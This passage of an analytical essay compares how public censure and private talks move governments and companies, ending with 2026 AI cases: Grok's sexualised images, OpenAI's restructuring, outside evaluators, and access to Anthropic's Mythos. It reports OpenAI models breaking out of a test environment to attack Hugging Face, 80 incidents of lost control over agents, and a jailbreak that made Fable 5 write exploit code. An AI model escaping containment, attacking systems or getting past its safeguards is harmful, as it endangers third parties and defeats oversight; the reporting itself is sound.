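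Where banks do withdraw, they hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as migrants, who pay more to send money home when fewer banks will handle it. Morse says Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, although banking rules unrelated to the FATF contributed to this. Vanuatu and Nauru each lost all their foreign banking links for a time. Even if a government gets off the list by passing a law, it can't make foreign banks return.

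A strong law may not stop much laundering either, and there are no good data to show whether it does. Morse reports that countries suffer fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting comprehensive laws, but she notes that these countries may be taking other precautions at the same time.

### Grades from one government

Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Officials at American embassies collect much of the evidence, so the public grading also involves regular private conversations with foreign ministries, prosecutors and local campaigners.

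The grades are as public as a UN resolution, but only one state issues them. They therefore help to separate publicity from the number of states applying pressure, two features that the common view doesn't distinguish. If public pressure worked only when many states applied it, the grades should achieve little.

In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) examined whether graded countries were quicker to criminalise all forms of trafficking. Using data from 2000 to 2011, they controlled for civil liberties, the number of women in parliament, neighbouring countries' laws and ratification of the UN's trafficking protocol. In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as countries outside it, though the effect varied with the grade.

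| Grade | Likelihood of passing the law in a given year, compared with an ungraded country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Countries on the watch list were well over twice as likely to act as those one step above it. After a country first fell to the watch list or below, the pace of legislation increased, and by the third year it had doubled. Kelley and Simmons conclude that governments respond to a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

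US aid seems to explain little of this. A country with a low grade can lose aid, but waivers usually prevent that. Aid by itself had no effect on legislation, and inclusion in the report was associated with new laws even in countries that received no aid. Some officials clearly cared about the grade for its own sake. When Pakistan moved off the watch list, its interior ministry said the change had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

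The result is good evidence that one powerful state's public criticism can change laws, but it has weaknesses. The department left countries out of the report mainly because it had too little information or saw too few cases of trafficking, and such countries had less reason to legislate. Comparing only the countries in the report avoids this problem, but a government's grade depends partly on its laws, and officials sometimes chose grades tactically, as when they put Jordan on the watch list to speed up a law that was already on its way. Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of tactical grading, and countries with low grades tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made them slower to legislate.

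The study also can't separate the effect of the grade from that of the embassy's work. A diplomat who visits a ministry every year can explain what the law should contain, and the coming grade gives the minister a reason to listen. The study also measured whether governments passed a law, not whether police enforced it, and for many governments passing a criminal law is a small concession.

### Settling a trade dispute before the ruling

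At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that thinks another has broken trade rules must first hold confidential talks with it. If those fail, a panel can issue a public ruling, and a defendant that loses and doesn't comply may face retaliatory tariffs. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt (2000) try to explain why defendants often concede before any ruling, even though the institution has no enforcement power of its own.

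A ruling can put the most pressure on a defendant government before it is issued, because settling lets the government avoid an official finding that it broke the rules. Once the government has lost, the finding is public and conceding will not erase it. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, compare a ruling to a fire alarm that alerts voters to a violation. They report that 63 percent of disputes end without a ruling. About half of these end in an agreed solution, and the rest end because the complaining government drops the case. A government may also settle to save legal fees.

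This is the combination described earlier, in which a sender asks privately and threatens to publicise a refusal. The threat depends on a ruling being a real prospect. From December 2019 the WTO's appeals body had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government could appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. That should have weakened the threat and the private bargaining that relied on it.

Private settlements can also harm other countries. Suppose Brazil complains about a European barrier to imported sugar. The European Union could remove the barrier for everyone, or quietly arrange to buy more from Brazil without improving access for other exporters. WTO rules forbid such favouritism, but other members can't easily object to terms they haven't seen.

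Kucik and Pelc looked for such deals in trade data from 242 disputes over goods. They tracked the defendant's imports of the disputed goods for five years after each dispute ended, adjusting for how much each country had sold before. After a private settlement, the defendant imported about $750,000 a year from the complaining country and $484,000 from the average other member, a gap of about 55 percent, though the figure in the article's text is 68 percent. After a public ruling, the gap was about 4 percent and not statistically significant.

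Kucik and Pelc checked whether the pattern might arise because governments are more likely to settle disputes that concern only two countries. They looked at complaints about anti-dumping duties, which usually target particular exporters. Of the 30 such disputes they list, 24 went to a ruling, so these cases do not explain the pattern. Settled disputes may still differ from those that went to a ruling in ways the researchers could not measure. Besides publicising a dispute, a ruling also sets out what the defendant must change.

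WTO members with an interest in a dispute can ask to sit in on the talks. When they did, countries outside the dispute sold more to the defendant after a settlement, but settlements were less likely. Kucik and Pelc suggest protecting outsiders by keeping the talks private and examining the terms afterwards, as some competition authorities do with settlements between companies.

### Penalty, exit or numbers?

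The number of accusers seems to matter least. Many countries passed new laws after the United States alone graded them, while Iran removed cameras after up to 30 governments voted against it. But the United States is not a typical lone accuser. A small state's grades would probably attract much less attention, and Kelley and Simmons think an accuser's standing is important. The number of accusers may still matter indirectly, when the extra ones bring a penalty.

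A penalty that follows automatically is more useful than one that needs a further vote, because it raises the chance that the target will suffer for refusing (p in the earlier inequality). Banks can act on the FATF's list without consulting anyone, whereas Russia or China can stop the Security Council from acting on the IAEA's report. But the trafficking laws in countries without American aid suggest that an automatic penalty isn't always necessary.

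A clear way out may matter even more, because exposure puts pressure on a target only if complying would end it. In the earlier worked example, exposure added 2 to the target's loss from refusing, and the public demand succeeded because the target would lose 7 by yielding and 8 by refusing. If the target sees only an even chance that yielding will end the exposure, its expected loss from yielding also rises to 8, and it has no reason to give way. Iran was in a similar position in November 2024. It had begun to do what Grossi asked, but the board censured it for something else. By contrast, the FATF tells a country which faults to fix, and the State Department revises its grades every year.

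These comparisons are seriously limited because the procedures require very different things of governments. Passing a law is a small concession for most governments, and they accept most minor requests even in the Universal Periodic Review, where refusal carries no penalty. Iran, by contrast, regards its nuclear programme as vital. The FATF's own record shows how much this difference matters, since Iran and North Korea have faced its harshest measures for years without doing enough to have them lifted.

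A well-designed list can therefore win modest changes from many governments at once if they have agreed on a standard for deciding who goes on it. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet agreed on one. For concessions on something a government considers vital, the better precedent is the 2013 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief and permission to continue some enrichment.

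## Which kind of pressure moves companies, including AI developers?

A company depends on people who can leave it or punish it. Customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares or vote against directors, employees can resign or organise, and regulators can impose fines or bans. A government that jails its critics has less to fear from these groups. Unlike a company, it can also rally a nationalist public by presenting criticism as an attack on the nation, as Chinese state media do.

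A company should therefore lose less than a government by yielding in public (a in the earlier inequality) and be hurt more by exposure (s). If so, public censure ought to work better on companies. But executives may fear that one visible concession will invite more demands, and some companies have a famous owner or a friendly government to defend them.

Investors who want a company to change mostly ask in private. *The Threat of Exit*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a survey of 143 institutional investors. Of these, 63 percent had held private talks with managers, and 18 percent had criticised managers publicly. Managers talk more readily when they don't risk public exposure.

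### Private requests from shareholders

Failed private talks between governments usually leave no record, but a pension fund keeps copies of its letters. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) used the correspondence of TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund. Between 1992 and 1996, the fund contacted 45 companies about corporate governance, the rules by which shareholders choose directors and hold them to account.

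The fund reached an agreement more than 95 percent of the time, and in over 70 percent of cases it did so without a shareholder vote on its proposal. Carleton and colleagues independently verified that at least 87 percent of the companies took steps to comply.

This is an impressive record, but the letters were not purely private pressure, because the fund could put its proposal to a shareholder vote, where managers risked losing in public. The study also had no comparison group of companies that the fund had criticised openly, so it shows that private requests can succeed, but not that publicity would have done worse.

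Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li found much lower success rates in a later study of one large investor that pressed American companies over environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The study, summarised in Karakaş's *Active Ownership* (2015), covered 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 companies. In each sequence, the investor sought a particular change.

| Subject of the request | Sequences | Success rate | Average number of contacts |
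|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental or social | 1,252 | 13% | 3.7 |
| Corporate governance | 900 | 24% | 2.2 |
| All | 2,152 | 18% | – |

Successful requests took nearly a year and a half on average. Part of the gap between 18 and 95 percent may come from how the researchers counted. The investor made about 3.5 requests per company, and if each had an independent 18 percent chance, about half of the companies would have granted at least one. The requests also differed, and Karakaş suggests that environmental and social improvements are costly, which would make them harder to win than a change in voting rules.

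Requests succeeded more often when the company had a reputation to protect and when the investor worked with other shareholders or interested groups. Both factors mattered most for environmental and social requests. Adding allies therefore seems to help with companies, much as Murdie and Davis found with governments. Fear of publicity may also influence companies in private talks.

Shares of companies that agreed beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1 percent over the year after the first contact, while the market did not react to failed requests. Some of these changes may have cost shareholders nothing, in which case v was low or even negative. Companies whose prospects were already improving may also have been more willing to agree.

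Investors who want seats on a company's board often settle with its directors before a vote. Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2019) found that settlements were more likely when the investor had a credible chance of winning and when the directors worried more about their reputations. They also found signs that settling helps directors save face. These settlements resemble the trade disputes that governments settle before a ruling.

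### Why CalPERS stopped publishing its list

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, publicly named badly performing companies for more than twenty years. Starting in 1987, it put 142 companies on its "Focus List", according to Compliance Week. In 2010 it decided to stop, partly because of a study by its consultant, Wilshire.

The study covered 155 companies that CalPERS approached between 1999 and 2008. CalPERS publicly named 59 of them and dealt with the other 96 only in private. The returns below come from CalPERS's *Focus List Methodology* (2010). They are relative to a stock market benchmark and averaged across the yearly groups with enough data.

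| Time since CalPERS first made contact | Companies it named | Companies it did not name |
|---|---|---|
| One year | −9.1% | +5.9% |
| Three years | −1.0% | +24.5% |
| Five years | −3.7% | +14.6% |

The gap is hard to interpret as evidence for private talks, largely because of CalPERS's own rules. The fund first spoke to every company privately, and after six months it named those that had not responded to its concerns and whose shares were still doing badly. Wilshire itself called the result "perhaps intuitive", because only the worst offenders reached the list.

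The timing makes this worse because Wilshire measured returns from the first contact, so the losses that put a company on the list also counted as part of its later performance. Suppose one company falls 10 percent behind the market in the first six months after contact, another keeps pace, and both match the market from then on. CalPERS puts the first company on its list. A year after first contact, that company is still 10 percent behind, even though the listing did it no harm.

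Share prices are also a poor measure of concessions, since a company can replace its directors as asked and still lose money. A few very large gains raised the averages, but only 47 of the 93 companies with five years of returns beat the benchmark.

CalPERS had a better reason for changing its approach. In its final round under the old system, 14 of the 15 companies it approached improved their governance and share performance, so it published no list that year. But those companies knew they might end up on the list. Their cooperation is at least as consistent with the threat of publicity having worked as with quiet talks working better.

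The fund also planned to keep using public pressure. According to PLANSPONSOR, it would still propose or back shareholder resolutions at companies that resisted, and it planned to use the press to win votes for those resolutions. Its publicity would now support a specific demand that shareholders would vote on.

Wilshire later extended the analysis to 188 companies. Junkin (2015), in *Update to The "CalPERS Effect" on Targeted Company Share Prices*, reports that their shares trailed the market by 39 percent over the three years before CalPERS contacted them and beat it by 12 percent over the next five. He credits the programme for the improvement but accepts that its effect is hard to isolate. CalPERS chose companies after several bad years, and some would have recovered anyway.

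### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Better evidence about publicity comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In May 2009 its national office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the thresholds, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below them.

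OSHA was more likely to publicise a $41,000 fine than a $39,000 one, though the workplaces fined should otherwise be much alike. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to study how publicising one employer's fine affected other employers. Because the fines were almost the same, the study could separate the effect of publicity from that of punishment, which few studies of governments can do as well.

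OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. Johnson's earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), found that the chance of a press release rose by only about 26 percentage points at the threshold, and adjusted for this. When a workplace was fined just under the threshold, later inspections of others in the same sector within five kilometres found an average of 2.36 violations. A press release reduced that average by 1.72, or 73 percent.

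Serious accidents appeared to decline too. Over the next three years, there were 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by accidents near workplaces whose original fine was just above the threshold. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance, which makes sense if managers mostly pay attention to news about their own industry.

In the published version, Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft put the figure at 40 or more, using a deliberately conservative method that ignored workplaces further away. The exact number is uncertain, but by either estimate a press release achieved far more than an inspection.

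*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that employers improved after press releases where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. The most likely explanation is that a press release gives workers an argument for safer conditions, which helps only if they have enough power to use it. In the inequality, s depends on whether someone who learns about the problem can penalize the company for it.

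The companies that OSHA named also seemed to improve, but Johnson had few repeat inspections to work with and calls that result suggestive. His main finding supports Kaire's argument that censuring governments may work mainly by deterring those not yet targeted.

### Grok and the sexualised images

No comparable study exists for AI developers. The few recent disputes involved several overlapping kinds of pressure, but the order of events can at least rule out some explanations.

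In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Victims and campaigners complained at once, and Musk initially responded to some of the pictures with laughing emojis.

| Date in January 2026 | Event | Kind of pressure or response |
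|---|---|---|
| 2 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to act | Legal threat |
| 3 | Musk warns that users who make illegal images will face consequences | Response |
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | Legal threat |
| 8 | Prime Minister Keir Starmer calls the images disgraceful | Criticism |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok | Legal step |
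| 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers | Response |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | Ban |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Legal threat |
| 14 | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opens an investigation | Legal threat |
| 14 | X says Grok will no longer edit photographs on the network to put real people in revealing clothes | Response |
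| 16 | Bonta sends xAI a formal demand to stop | Legal threat |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | Legal threat |

Criticism alone had only a few days to work before governments added legal threats, and Musk warned users the day after the first threat. The limit on 9 January came on the day of Ofcom's deadline. It was close to a token concession, because subscribers could still make the images and Grok's separate app remained available to everyone. The broader restriction followed two national bans and Ofcom's investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

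The order of events is therefore weak evidence that coercive pressure worked better than complaint. It is weak because criticism was growing too, and the same outrage probably drove both the governments and the company. It is also impossible to tell which threat was decisive, because Indonesia and Malaysia had already imposed their penalty, while Britain and the European Union could impose a much larger one.

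X also had a clear way to get the bans lifted. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X told their officials what safeguards it was adding. The public penalties therefore led to direct talks about the terms for ending them. But the concession was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even after being told they had not consented.

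Companies may lack a nation to defend, but an American company facing foreign regulators can sometimes rally support at home. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X, and a Republican congresswoman threatened legislation to sanction Britain if it blocked the network.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Public criticism of OpenAI took place alongside confidential talks for most of a year. The company began as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit business that it controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would hold shares in it but give up control.

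The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, had authority over the nonprofit's charitable assets. Both were already asking questions in April 2025, when a group including former employees and prominent AI researchers published an open letter urging them to stop OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

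The campaign continued in August, when more than 100 people signed another open letter asking OpenAI to explain what the new structure would mean for its mission. In September Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, met with the company and wrote to its board. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*, they noted that the plan was "subject to review", cited reports linking chatbots to recent suicides, and urged the company to strengthen safety while the talks went on.

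On 28 October both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed. The nonprofit would hold a stake of about 26 percent in the business and appoint its directors, who had to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security. A safety committee under the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The attorneys general kept the power to monitor the company and take it to court. In return, OpenAI got a conventional share structure that made it easier to raise money.

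This was a real concession, since OpenAI's December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. But it fell short of what the April signatories wanted, and they could reasonably doubt how independent the nonprofit's board would be from the business it was meant to control.

The talks probably mattered more than the letters, because only the attorneys general could block the plan. OpenAI also risked losing billions of dollars of promised investment from the Japanese investor SoftBank if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. But the letters were addressed to the attorneys general, much as #Freethe20 seems to have influenced mainly the American government. The letters may have made it harder for them to approve the original plan. Nobody has published evidence from inside either office that would show whether the letters had this effect, and Musk was suing to stop the restructuring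 at the same time.

The private relationship later turned into open conflict. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

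Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were cases OpenAI had reported to his office of losing control of AI agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company's reports to a regulator can therefore become the basis of public censure, which gives other companies a reason to volunteer less information.

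The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each incident once, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, however. An order restricting how the company tests its models would matter far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### How outside evaluators got inside

Outside researchers had tested AI models for years, usually with limited access and on terms set by the developers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these researchers work inside the companies.

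Public alarm preceded the agreements. After the attack on Hugging Face had shaken the industry, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September and accused leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise, as LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports.

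Amodei gave reasons other than Coxon's resignation. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had also been building its system of outside evaluators since the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The resignation may have affected the timing or generosity of the offer, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had another reason to look trustworthy.

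The companies and evaluators then bargained over the details in private. Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A follow-up Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own proposed terms on 14 October, and Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day. The leak, METR's proposal and the last stage of negotiation all fell within one week, so the timing cannot show which of them moved the company.

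OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The best documented is with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What the developer gives | Company computers, office space, and internal tools like those of its own risk teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring records and computing power |
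| What it withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Internal Slack messages and free contact with staff |
| Control over publication | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The evaluators gave up some freedom too. METR must accept Anthropic's redactions, though it can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Both companies chose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a weakness. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval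 to publish, unlike METR.

OpenAI's terms look weaker than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the programme but considered the promise broken. He could make that criticism because Altman had promised in public, but this audience cost did not make OpenAI keep its word in full, at least in this first phase.

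The government also had a part in this. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that it and other companies made in late September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the passage it quotes says only that the assessments support what OpenAI had agreed to. Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before the Accord, so the Accord cannot explain the original offer, though it may have helped turn that offer into contracts. California's lawsuit cannot explain the agreements either, since it came on the day OpenAI announced them.

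### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared in a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories at first, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

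They had specific complaints. In February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, and the Center accused it of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The statement called on readers to reject the company's conduct but did not name a step that would satisfy the signatories. Like Iran in November 2024, Anthropic could not be sure that any concession would end the criticism.

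The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the statement's signatories, urged investors to think twice. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who had already agreed to buy had little time to reconsider, so the sale is a poor test of whether the statement could change investors' minds.

It would be unfair to conclude from the statement and the evaluator agreements that confidential talks won access while public censure won nothing. Anthropic had reached its agreement with METR a month before the statement, so the statement did not affect it. The demands were also very different. In the terms used for prisoners, access was a fairly low-value concession, because letting six people inspect the company's work requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy and staff time but leaves it free to keep building.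 A pause would be a high-value concession, because restoring the promise to pause could make Anthropic lose the race with OpenAI.

There was some overlap between the critics and the negotiators. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed the statement a month after Anthropic said it was in early talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Private access can also lead to public criticism later, because Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks and incidents. A report from inside the company could identify a particular fault and how to fix it, which the statement did not do.

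## What has opened access to withheld AI systems?

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI were there to examine the companies' work. Other outsiders want to use a model that its developer keeps from the public, or to use a model in ways its developer forbids. In 2026, the European Union spent months trying to obtain Anthropic's Mythos, and the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its Claude models.

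### Why developers withhold models and outsiders want them

Anthropic's AI model Mythos is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, which the software's owners can repair and attackers can use to break in. Anthropic therefore gave access only to chosen organisations when it previewed Mythos in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 organisations had access at first, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a Lithuanian news report. By June about 200 did, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

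Governments have their own reasons to restrict a model. In early June, Mint reported that the United States was said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments because it wanted to keep its lead in AI. The administration said it worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

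A developer can also withhold a model for commercial reasons, such as to stop rivals from studying it. That motive was probably weak here, because Anthropic said in late May that it expected to offer models of this class to all its customers within weeks, once it had stronger safeguards, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

Some outsiders want access to test a model's dangers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Mythos before its launch. Others want to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get similar tools, but repairs can be slow. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45 percent of surveyed EU companies that run IT systems for others needed over three months to install urgent fixes on their most important systems. Mythos could help such companies find more flaws without helping them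 fix those flaws any faster.

Governments also dislike depending on a foreign supplier for something so useful. Access to an American model does little to reduce that dependence, because the US government may be able to cut it off.

### Europe's talks with Anthropic

When Anthropic previewed Mythos, the British institute was the only known body outside the United States with access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, held several meetings with Anthropic over the following weeks, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May. Anthropic told them it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint, so the Commission also raised the matter with Washington.

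By 1 June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the terms were not settled. One open question was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited the offer to the Commission's direct engagement with Anthropic, though he had an interest in saying so. According to Mediafax, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said he wanted to make Mythos available to governments allied with the United States. The talks may therefore have brought forward an offer that Anthropic would have made anyway.

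OpenAI had moved sooner, giving the EU access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. This made Anthropic look less forthcoming, and the Commission could have cited it in the talks, though nobody has shown that it did. It also raises some doubt about how firmly Washington opposed sharing such models at that point. American officials may have considered Mythos more sensitive, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than it had to be. Even if Anthropic did need permission, it may have found that a convenient reason to withhold access.

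On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The Commission then publicly warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

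Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but ENISA still had no access. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 but said it would not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions made harder.

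### Why Washington cut off access and restored it

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

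Anthropic gave a fuller account later that month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government issued its order after learning of their report. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

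The US government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and he let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. Four days later he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them.

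Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan adds that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It did so in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

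The classifier addressed the specific complaint about Fable 5, but it can't fully explain the reversal. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, yet it became available again first, presumably because the government could approve each recipient. And if weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, blocking the technique did little to hinder attackers. The classifier may have mattered mainly because officials could check its results.

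Anthropic's promises probably mattered too. They included giving the government access to models before release, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but the promises gave the administration more influence over future releases than a single repair would have.

Private talks produced both the fix and the promises. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei kept his distance, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. The officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic therefore knew that complying would end the penalty, just as a country on the FATF's money-laundering list knows that complying will get it removed.

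Anthropic objected publicly on the first day, arguing that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry. But it complied at once and called the order a misunderstanding, and the two sides settled within 18 days. Open disagreement didn't prevent a deal, but it may not have helped much either, because cutting off so many users already gave both sides a strong reason to hurry.

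Lutnick readily shared the credit, posting on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Reagan had to promise silence before Moscow would let the Pentecostal families go, but in this case neither the department nor Anthropic seems to have lost much by cooperating publicly.

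There is even less evidence that European complaints changed anything. Twelve days after the Commission warned about discrimination, Washington restored access only for American organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Lutnick gave security reasons for this. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. That argument may have influenced European governments more than it influenced Washington.

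### Access that loses its value

ENISA's access was a real concession, but a partial one. The table sets it beside the access others received.

| Recipient | What it received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The original Mythos before launch | Mythos 5.1, according to one unnamed source |
| Glasswing partners in the United States | Mythos from April, and Mythos 5 again for some of them from late June | Uninterrupted access to Mythos 5 |
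| ENISA, from Anthropic | Mythos 5 by September | Mythos 5.1 |
| ENISA, from OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and later OpenAI's newest models | – |

Access to one version of a model loses value once a newer one exists, even if nobody withdraws it. Anthropic made its offer to the EU in late May, and by the time ENISA could use Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version. A developer that releases models this quickly can grant access to an older model while giving up little, and slow negotiations make this easier.

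How much this matters depends on what the recipient wants. A flaw that ENISA finds with Mythos 5 is as real as one found with Mythos 5.1, so an older model is still useful for repairing software. Testing an older model is much less useful for learning what the newest one can do. OpenAI's arrangement looks better for that purpose. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. An outsider bargaining for access should therefore ask for later versions as well, since access to one named model may be of little use if the model is outdated by the time the developer provides it.

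Britain's institute reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had worked with Anthropic from the start and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This suggests that the limit had little to do with how the EU had asked. More likely, Washington or Anthropic made a decision that covered foreign governments in general, though it is unclear which of them did.

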